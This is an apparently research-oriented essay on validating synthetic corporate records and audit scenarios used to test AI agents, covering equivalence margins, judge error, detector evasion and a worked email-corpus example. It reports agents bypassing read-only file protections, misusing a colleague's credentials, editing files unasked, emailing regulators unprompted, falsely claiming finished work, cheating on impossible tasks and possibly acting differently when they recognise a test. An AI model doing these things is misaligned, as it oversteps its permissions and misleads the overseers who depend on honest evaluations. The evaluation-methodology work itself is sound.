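
For rare behavior, a margin expressed as a ratio is more informative than one in percentage points. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is about √(2/k), with k cases of the behavior in each condition. If the true rates are equal, a test to show that they are within a factor of two needs about 36 cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of passing. At a rate of one in a thousand, that requires about 36,000 runs on real records and as many on synthetic ones.

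Mistakes by the judge also make equivalence easier to claim. If a judge catches a share s of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other runs, then

observed difference = (s − f) × true difference

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, a true difference of 5 points appears as 3. A poor judge therefore makes a difference harder to find, which gives researchers a reason to use a good judge in an ordinary significance test but a poor one in an equivalence test. For an equivalence test, the tester should report the judge's error rates on both real and synthetic runs. If the judge makes more mistakes on synthetic runs than on real ones, it can also create a difference that doesn't exist.

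### What happened when audits became more realistic

Kissane and colleagues checked whether their more realistic coding audits changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible tasks. They found no significant difference, with 50 audits in each condition. When they repeated the experiment with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, the rate rose slightly, but the error bars were wide.

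Fifty audits per condition can't show equivalence at any useful margin. Even if the observed rates were identical, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 9 points in each direction at a cheating rate of 8%, and about 16 points at a rate of 50%. The experiment also compared two simulations, and even the better one lost two-thirds of its comparisons with real sessions, so the model could have recognized both as tests. Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is at least 99% confident about whether it is in a test.

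In the larger study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the target models' behavior did change. Language-model judges scored how concerning that behavior was in 149 scenarios, first with ordinary Petri and then with repeated critique of the auditor's actions. With critique, the score rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the critics had made the audits less blunt, more gradual and longer. The share that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6. The targets were therefore responding to different situations. This is a simpler explanation than that three models had been hiding bad behavior from the examiner and that GPT-5.5 had been misbehaving because it thought nothing was at stake.

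GPT-5.5's worst scores in the original audits came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through ordinary channels. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the original audits, but went along when the harm was part of routine work for a plausible colleague, often after its own reasoning had identified the problem. In the more realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user and claimed to have done things it hadn't done. It also skipped approval steps, which the instructions in the original audits did not include.

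These findings are useful for understanding the models, but they don't isolate the effect of realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite tests of Gemini agents with an auditing tool called Gram that have the same problem. Measured sabotage fell almost to zero when the testers both made the surroundings more realistic and nudged the agent less toward misbehavior. To measure the effect of realism, a tester has to change the surrounding records while keeping the temptation, pressure and session length the same.

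### Forecasts from real conversations

AI companies can compare tests with real use because they keep records of that use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made this comparison at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took real conversations with an older model, deleted everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of up to 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates after the new model's release.

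Across 60 combinations of model and behavior, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some behaviors are far more common than others whichever model is in use. Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well as simply assuming they would match its predecessor's. But the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

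Williams and colleagues also ran something close to a proper equivalence test. They regenerated replies to GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared them with GPT-5.4's behavior in actual use. Because the model and the conversations were the same on both sides, the remaining differences came from the simulated environment, where tools, for example, gave different results. These differences caused most of the largest forecasting errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

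The worst actual forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls a search tool as though it were a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. If agents in a synthetic company are similarly sensitive to their tools, the company will need file search, a calendar and error messages that work like real ones, as well as convincing emails.

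The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Those are the parts of OpenAI's traffic that most resemble an agent working on company records. However, Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools for OpenAI's internal agents.

Outside researchers don't have such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether the public WildChat collection could replace them. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT. In a sample that size, a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

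The predictions were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average, 95% of them were within a factor of 11, and the correlation was 0.65. Since WildChat consists of real conversations, these results provide a baseline for how much two sets of real data can differ. A model's measured rate of misbehavior can easily change by a factor of three when the tester replaces one set of real users with another. A synthetic corpus that came within a factor of three would therefore do about as well as old real data. Such an error would be far too large for a test with a 3-point margin on a behavior that occurs 8% of the time, but it could be acceptable for a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

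For the six behaviors most related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. A few very large errors probably account for much of this, since only 5% of all predictions were off by more than a factor of 11. Still, WildChat's conversations are short and mostly involve no tools, so agreement on ordinary chat is weak evidence about agents. Sheahan and Carroll draw the same conclusion and call for public collections of long agent sessions.

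### Continuing real coding sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions in the public SWE-Chat dataset. A language model chose a natural place to cut each session. An auditor then played the user and simulated the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering toward one of three situations. With three models under test, this made 900 audits:

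- The agent's login fails, and a colleague's working login is in a nearby file. The models used it in 1% to 6% of audits, with DeepSeek V4 Pro highest.
- The agent needs to edit a file that the system has marked read-only. The models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits, with GPT-5.6 Terra highest.
- The user asks only questions and never requests a change. The models changed files anyway in 6% to 31% of audits, with Kimi K3 highest.

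The continuations kept nearly all the realism of their source sessions. Their win rate against other real sessions was 1.2 points lower than that of the sources (95% confidence interval −4.0 to +1.5 points, based on ten sessions). Whether this result establishes equivalence in realism depends on the margin, since it would at 5 points but not at 3.

However, synthetic sessions can look as realistic as real ones without agents behaving the same way in both. Lim and Neo had no real sessions in which the same models faced the same situations, so their rates can't be compared with real ones. In some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so the 1% to 6% figure includes runs in which it had no chance to misuse it. The original sessions were also all by Claude, while the audited models came from other companies, and a model may behave differently if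 it notices that somebody else wrote the first half of its work.

In a follow-up experiment, Lim and Neo repeated the read-only test after adding a short project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, and Kimi K3's rate fell to 13%. A real company may have dozens of such rules in handbooks, old emails and onboarding documents. If a synthetic company lacks the relevant rule, an agent's rate could change by 90 percentage points, even though no reader would find the corpus less realistic.

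### Rankings on real and synthetic tests

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five OpenAI models by how often they showed each kind of misbehavior, once on WildChat and once in actual use. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. This is clearly better than chance, but a tester who used WildChat to choose between two similar models would often choose wrongly.

A comparison with Petri's synthetic scenarios gave a much higher figure. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

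The two rankings are surprisingly similar for tests with so little in common. WildChat prompts are mostly brief and ordinary, whereas Petri's auditors try to provoke deception and other serious misconduct over many turns. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may measure general quality, such as knowing when to refuse or admit uncertainty. Release dates may also contribute, because newer models tended to score better on both tests, and any two measures that improve with each generation would rank old and new models similarly. Comparing models released within the same few months would be a stricter test. Similar rankings also don't imply similar rates of misconduct, because Petri's scenarios could provoke it a thousand times as often as ordinary use without changing the ranking.

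Rankings are less stable in insider-threat detection. Yu and colleagues tested four detectors on CERT and on the three organizations they simulated in ChimeraLog. A detector based on graphs of user activity came second on CERT, but last on two of the ChimeraLog organizations and third on the other. The rank correlation between CERT and each of the three organizations is 0.4. With only four detectors, a correlation that high could easily be due to chance. Both datasets are also synthetic, so nobody knows which ranking, if either, would hold at a real company.

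### Programs trained on synthetic records

The synthetic epilepsy letters of Gan and colleagues show that data can be easy to recognize and still be useful. Two neurologists could tell most of the letters from real ones, but language models trained on them learned to extract how often a patient has seizures from real letters. Gan and colleagues tested the models on 300 real letters that senior clinicians had labeled, with ten possible categories. These are the results for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google:

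| Training letters | What the model learned to write | Real letters classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,481 real | Seizures per month | 74.3% |
| 1,797 synthetic | Seizures per month | 67.8% |
| 1,797 synthetic | Reasoning, a structured label and supporting quotes | 75.0% |
| 15,000 synthetic | Reasoning, a structured label and supporting quotes | 78.7% |

In Gan and colleagues' study, the model scored 6.5 points higher after training on real letters than on synthetic ones when it had to learn the same output from a similar number of letters. The other six models followed the same pattern, with 68% to 72% correct after training on synthetic letters and 74% to 80% after training on real ones. With only 300 test letters, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Gan and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic letters can match or exceed training on real ones.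 This is true of their complete method, but the table shows that its advantage came from richer labels and more letters.

In the same study, the MedGemma model that had learned from real letters classified 74.3% of real letters correctly, but only 44.6% of synthetic ones. Much of this gap came from the mix of cases. The correct answer was "unknown", which is relatively easy, for 54% of the real letters and 27% of the synthetic ones. On a more balanced set of 150 real letters, the model scored 55.0%. The remaining gap of about 10 points could reflect the writing or the remaining differences in the mix. A hospital that had tested the model only on synthetic letters would have badly underestimated its accuracy on real ones.

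Yu and colleagues found an even larger failure when they trained detectors on CERT and tested them on ChimeraLog. Three of the four detectors labeled every record an attack, although only 30% were. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that systems trained only on synthetic data fail in realistic settings, but ChimeraLog is synthetic too. Detectors often fail this way when the new data have a different scale, for example because employees log many more events per day. The published figures also need checking, because the detectors' results on the simulated technology company imply that roughly 40% to 50% of its records were attacks, while the cross-dataset test implies 30% for the same company.

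Some programs treat synthetic and real text differently without measuring realism. A membership-inference test estimates whether a particular text was part of a model's training data, usually by measuring how predictable the text is to the model. To check such a test, researchers need some texts that were certainly not in the training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, show that using synthetic texts for this purpose can reverse the result. They ran five tests on GPT-Neo, an older open model, using Wikipedia text from its training data. The simplest test had an AUROC of 0.66 when the unseen texts were written by people. The AUROC fell to 0.20 when those texts were replaced with versions that Llama 3.1 had continued from their opening words, which means the test usually rated the synthetic text as more likely to be training data than the real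 training data.

The effect depends on the test and the generator. A test that adjusts for how well a text compresses stayed above 0.5, as did one that compares two models, at least on text by Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5. But Naseh and Mireshghallah are right to warn about other tools that rely on predictability. If a company checks whether its internal assistant has memorized confidential emails, using synthetic emails as the unseen comparison could make a serious leak look harmless.

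### Who can supply the real records

None of these studies ran the same agent on a real company's records and on a synthetic counterpart. The company that owns the records could make this comparison most easily. A software supplier could do it with its customers' permission, and an AI developer with the permission of its business users. CompanyBench, which is based on a real firm's records, could provide the real half of the comparison if somebody generated a matching synthetic firm.

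Real records must be prepared before agents can be tested on them, and the preparation changes them. *RealClawBench* (2026) turns real sessions with a coding agent called OpenClaw into benchmark tasks. The raw sessions may contain private information, depend on files on the user's computer, leave the user's intention unstated, or have no clear standard for success. The benchmark's builders therefore keep only sessions whose purpose and starting files they can reconstruct, and rewrite each request as a standalone instruction. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes much of the mess that distinguishes real work from synthetic tasks. An agent might then behave the same on real and synthetic tasks because the cleaning made the real ones more like the synthetic ones. A tester with access to the original sessions could check this by running the agent on some tasks before and after the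 cleaning.

Temptations to misbehave are the hardest part to match between real and synthetic archives. Few companies have a documented cover-up they could share, and even a large firm may have no case in which an agent could have read a colleague's mail unnoticed. The tester can plant the same invented incident in both archives, as in the password example, or use records from a closed investigation. But with only one or two genuine incidents, the tester would learn little about how an agent behaves in others, even from thousands of runs.

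Equivalence on a routine task is also weak evidence of equivalence when an agent faces a temptation. Whether the company exists is irrelevant to listing overdue invoices, so an agent may do that task identically on real and synthetic data. It matters more when an agent must decide whether to report a crime or copy a password. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models also responded differently to the same changes in their audits, which suggests that equivalence for one model may not hold for another.

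A tester can support a broader claim by defining a set of tasks, such as everything an accounts clerk does with email, and testing a random sample of them. If all 20 tasks in a sample show equivalence, and each result is correct, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the tasks in the full set would fail to show it. At 1,400 runs per task on each of the real and synthetic data, the sample would take 56,000 runs, half of them on a real company's records.

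## Where the methods disagree and how to combine them

A corpus can pass one test and fail another because the tests rely on different evidence. People notice when a buyer asks for brackets he has already received, while a word-counting classifier detects that everyone in the company writes "Dear".

### Text that fools people but not classifiers

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) reports an early case of this disagreement, in text generated by GPT-2. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one. The study compared three rules for picking. Classifiers based on the language model BERT and university students who had practiced on ten examples judged passages of up to 192 tokens.

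| Tokens the program could pick from | Students' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |
| The most likely ones, up to 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| All of them | 71% | 79% |

Restricting the choice to 40 tokens prevents most of the odd words and contradictions that people notice. It also makes common words too common, which the classifier detected but the students missed. The evidence for the general trade-off the paper describes comes mainly from the first row. The other two rules gave similar results, and both students and classifiers found text from the 96% rule slightly easier to recognize.

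The classifiers also depended heavily on the rule. One trained on the 40-token text was right 90% of the time on similar text, but only 44% of the time when the program could pick any token. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, found that small changes to such settings could reduce a detector's AUROC from nearly 100% to 1%. But a detector with an AUROC of 1% ranks the texts almost perfectly in reverse, so the two kinds are still easy to separate.

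In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They showed more than 3,800 people a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the participants had to find the AI's answer and half the human's. They also gave the task to the GPT models and trained a simple classifier on 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typos. They measured performance as sensitivity, where 0 is guessing and, in this design, 1 corresponds to roughly 70% accuracy and 2 to roughly 85%.

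| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model looking for the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model looking for the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Accuracy of the simple classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |

GPT-5's answers were harder to identify than GPT-4's for both people and the classifier, so in this case fooling people did not make the text easier for the classifier to detect. But people lost most of their ability to identify the answers, while the classifier lost little. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a failure of encoding, where the text contains no information about its source, from a failure of readout, where the information is there but the judge doesn't use it. People mostly failed at readout. They still relied on length, which had given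 GPT-4 away, even though GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long and punctuation and typos had become better clues.

People also did better when they had to find the AI's answer, so testers who want a strict forced-choice test should ask raters to pick the synthetic record.

Some changes make synthetic text harder for both people and classifiers to detect. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), fine-tuning a model on real tweets made its output harder for people to recognize and lowered a classifier's accuracy by nearly 30 points. People may also notice differences that the measured features don't capture. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Tabach had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan their work. Judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, although Tabach found no difference between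 the groups in any measured feature. This evidence is weak because 21 writers are too few to show that the features were the same, and the comparisons reused the same few pieces.

### Tuning a corpus against its own judge

If a builder keeps revising a corpus until a judge accepts it, the judge's score will rise even if the corpus hardly improves, partly because of luck. Suppose a builder makes ten equally realistic versions, each with a true win rate of 20%, and tests each on 50 independent pairs. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 29%.

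Ahlqvist and colleagues selected the most realistic of several versions of each audit. About half of the apparent gain remained in fresh comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, but none remained with Claude Opus 4.8. The selected Opus versions won 4.6% of the comparisons used to choose them and 1.6% of fresh ones, slightly less than the 2.0% for ordinary audits.

Tuning can also remove only the faults that one judge detects. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had mostly small open models write 20 replies to each social media post and kept the one a random forest rated most human. This typically lowered the accuracy of a separately trained BERT classifier by 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning between the generated replies and the real users' replies was 0.19, compared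 with 0.25 before any tuning. A company corpus tuned this way could contain a reply from Ferrante that is convincingly terse but gets the number of brackets wrong.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tests models trained to evade one detector. That detector's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, though reversing its scores would bring it back to 0.65. A detector based on writing style scored 0.97 before the training and 0.96 after. The style detector had 100 examples of the original model's writing, which a corpus tester can also easily get. The paper also introduces a system whose individual texts evaded the style detector, but its output became recognizable again when detectors could examine enough texts together, as an agent that reads a whole mailbox can.

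The remedy is to keep some judges and some real records out of the tuning. A held-out judge shows whether the gain depended on the first judge's quirks, and held-out records show whether it depended on the particular records used for comparison. Once a builder has used a held-out judge or record to guide a repair, the tester needs to replace it.

A second language model may be too similar to the first to serve as a separate check. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 42 judge models and found that, on subjective questions, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did but agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much. Most of this gap disappeared on a question with a checkable answer. The problem should therefore be worse for realism scores from 0 to 10 than for forced choices about whether a record is real, which can be checked.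 Even with forced choices, several models can miss the same fault, so the final tests should also include people and a newly trained classifier.

The judge's prompt also needs to be tested on fresh data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers revised a judge's prompt to match their labels on 540 examples. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model they used for the revisions, agreement with people was 0.56 on those examples (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only 0.35 on 108 new ones. The task was checking whether texts were faithful to their source data, but a realism judge could easily have the same problem.

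### Testing a planted item

A safety test may depend on a single message, such as an email in which a manager orders a colleague to delete a failed inspection report. The tester may have no real example to compare it with. Tests of the whole corpus can't assess that message either, because one message in 50,000 barely changes any average.

The tester can separate the two problems by first removing the item and comparing the surrounding records with real ones, then putting it back and running the discriminators again to see how much their outputs change. Inserting the same item into the real archive shows whether it would look suspicious even among genuine records.

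Comparing the planted email with a harmless version helps explain any change. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of emails for an invented company, one legitimate and one fraudulent, with a similar scenario, tone and subject. They also gave some legitimate emails suspicious features such as links and deadlines, so that no single feature revealed which emails were fraudulent. If Ferrante's planted email gives Hollis a colleague's password, the harmless version could give him the colleague's phone extension, in the same thread and at the same length. Other passwords should appear elsewhere in the archive, in messages unrelated to the test.

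The following illustrative numbers show the share of mailboxes that a model judge labels synthetic:

| | No added message | Harmless twin | Planted password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real archive | 10% | 12% | 45% |
| Synthetic archive | 35% | 37% | 70% |

The password adds 35 points in both archives and the twin adds only 2, so the judge is reacting to the content of the message. Better surrounding records could lower the 70% to about 45% at most. If the twin had also added 30 points, the likely cause would be the way the tester wrote or inserted the messages. If the password had raised suspicion only in the synthetic archive, it would probably have been because it clashed with the records around it. The tester should repeat the test with perhaps 20 versions of the item in different mailboxes, because a single wording may be unusually good or bad.

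The real records should include some genuine misconduct too. Lim and Neo, for example, included 10 sessions with misbehavior among the 30 real sessions in their comparison set.

Testers can use the same with-and-without comparison for other parts of the environment. When Ahlqvist and colleagues ran agents in real software, they also had judges compare the transcripts with that software's instructions, tool definitions and reminders removed. Most of the improvement in realism remained for most models, but it disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so that model's whole gain came from the added software text.

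Making an item more believable can also remove the temptation, as it did in some of the same study's audits of GPT-5.5. In the more realistic version of one audit, a power station's emissions stayed within the legal limit and nobody was about to file a false report, so there was little to tempt GPT-5.5. After every repair, evaluators should check that the agent can still find the planted item and has a real opportunity to misuse it.

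### A worked validation of 50,000 messages

Suppose a builder has generated 50,000 emails, covering six months, for the 100-employee distributor where Hollis and Ferrante work. The company data, results and margins in this example are illustrative.

The builder first states that the corpus will be used to estimate how often a particular agent uses a colleague's password while chasing late orders. The equivalence margin for this behavior is 5 percentage points. For the discrimination tests, a classifier may be at most 5 points better at separating the synthetic company from a real one than at separating two real ones. Judges in forced-choice tests must choose correctly between 45% and 55% of the time. The builder records and dates these limits before seeing any results.

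Two real distributors agree to private comparisons, so the tester does not need the Enron emails. The tester divides each firm's departments into three groups and discards mail sent between groups. The builder may use the first group for development, but the other two stay sealed until the builder has finished a version. The tester also divides the synthetic mail, keeping messages from the same template in the same group. The 2,000 synthetic emails in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) carry template labels for this purpose.

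Next, the tester compares the two distributors to measure the real-versus-real baseline. The tester then runs the tests of the synthetic corpus in order of effort, first statistics, then the classifier, the model judge and finally human raters. This order keeps people from spending hours finding faults that a program could have found in a minute.

A ready-made AI-text detector is also easy to use, but it may raise too many false alarms. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that the strongest public detectors flagged 71% to 98% of formal human essays at a setting meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Such a detector could flag a real company's announcements just as readily.

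| Test | Two real distributors | First version | Repaired version, sealed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in message length (D) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Average burstiness of an employee's mail | 0.62 and 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Classifier accuracy on single messages | 71% | 93% | 72% |
| Model judge's accuracy on pairs of mailboxes | 50% by chance | Not run | 81% |
| Human accuracy on pairs of threads | 50% by chance | Not run | 54% |

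The first version fails the statistical checks and the classifier test, so the tester stops testing. The builder then changes the generator instead of editing individual messages. Giving the generator real messages as examples may help more than describing each employee's personality. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, examples of a user's writing lowered detection by about 2 to 6 points, while personality descriptions made almost no difference. The examples must come from the development group, and the tester should check that the generator hasn't copied them.

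A judge's explanations of its choices can mislead the builder. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 named many of the features that influenced its choices but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, but it tended to choose detailed answers as human. A builder who cut details because of this explanation could make the corpus look worse to the same judge. The builder therefore has to measure again after each repair to know whether it worked.

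When the repaired version passes on the development group, the tester opens the first sealed group. This round uses a newly trained classifier, a judge model from a different company and raters who have not seen the corpus.

The classifier is now 1 point above the baseline, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 4 points, which is within the margin. The builder can say that this kind of classifier separates the synthetic messages from a real distributor's about as well as it separates two real distributors' messages. The raters were right in 162 of 300 choices (54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 60%). This doesn't support the claim that people can't tell the difference, because the interval extends above 55%.

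The model judge's 81% accuracy rules out any claim that the mailboxes are indistinguishable from real ones. The formula for forced choices puts the total variation distance at about 0.38 or more, before allowing for sampling error. Good results on the other tests don't cancel this one, so the tester should not average the scores or take a majority vote.

Running many tests creates false failures. If a tester checks ten independent features at the 5% level, a perfect corpus has about a 40% chance of failing at least one, so an isolated narrow failure is a reason to repeat the test on fresh records. Requiring a pass on every test also calls for large samples, because a sound corpus with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only about a third of the time.

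The builder could now repair the mailboxes and use the second sealed group for another round. But the corpus may already be good enough for its stated use, and the tester can check this because one of the real distributors allows the agent to be run on an isolated copy of its archive. The tester plants the same password in both archives and runs the agent 630 times on each. The agent uses the password in 44 synthetic runs (7.0%) and 54 real ones (8.6%). If the runs are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is −4.1 to 0.9 points, which lies within the 5-point margin.

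The builder can therefore claim that replacing this real archive with the synthetic one changed this agent's rate by less than 5 points, even though a model judge can usually recognize the synthetic mailboxes. The builder can't claim that the agent would use a genuine password about 8% of the time, because the planted email is invented in both archives and raised the judge's suspicion in both.

Other outcomes would support different claims:

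| Outcome | What the builder could claim |
|---|---|
| Every discriminator stays within its margin, with no behavioral test | These discriminators found no more than the agreed difference. The agent's behavior at a real firm remains unknown. |
| Every discriminator stays within its margin, but behavior differs by more than 5 points | The agent responds to something that the discriminators missed, and the corpus is unsuitable for estimating this rate. |
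| The interval for the behavioral difference extends beyond 5 points on either side but includes 0 | Nothing about equivalence until the tester has more runs. |
| A discriminator succeeds, and no real archive is available for a behavioral test | The measured rate applies to a simulated company that the agent may be able to recognize. |

The published results should include the failed first version, the judge's 81%, the number of repair rounds and any tests the builder dropped. Without the number of rounds, a reader can't tell how much of the final score may be luck. The builder should also name the judge models and their versions, and should keep the second group sealed until they change the generator or want to test a new agent.
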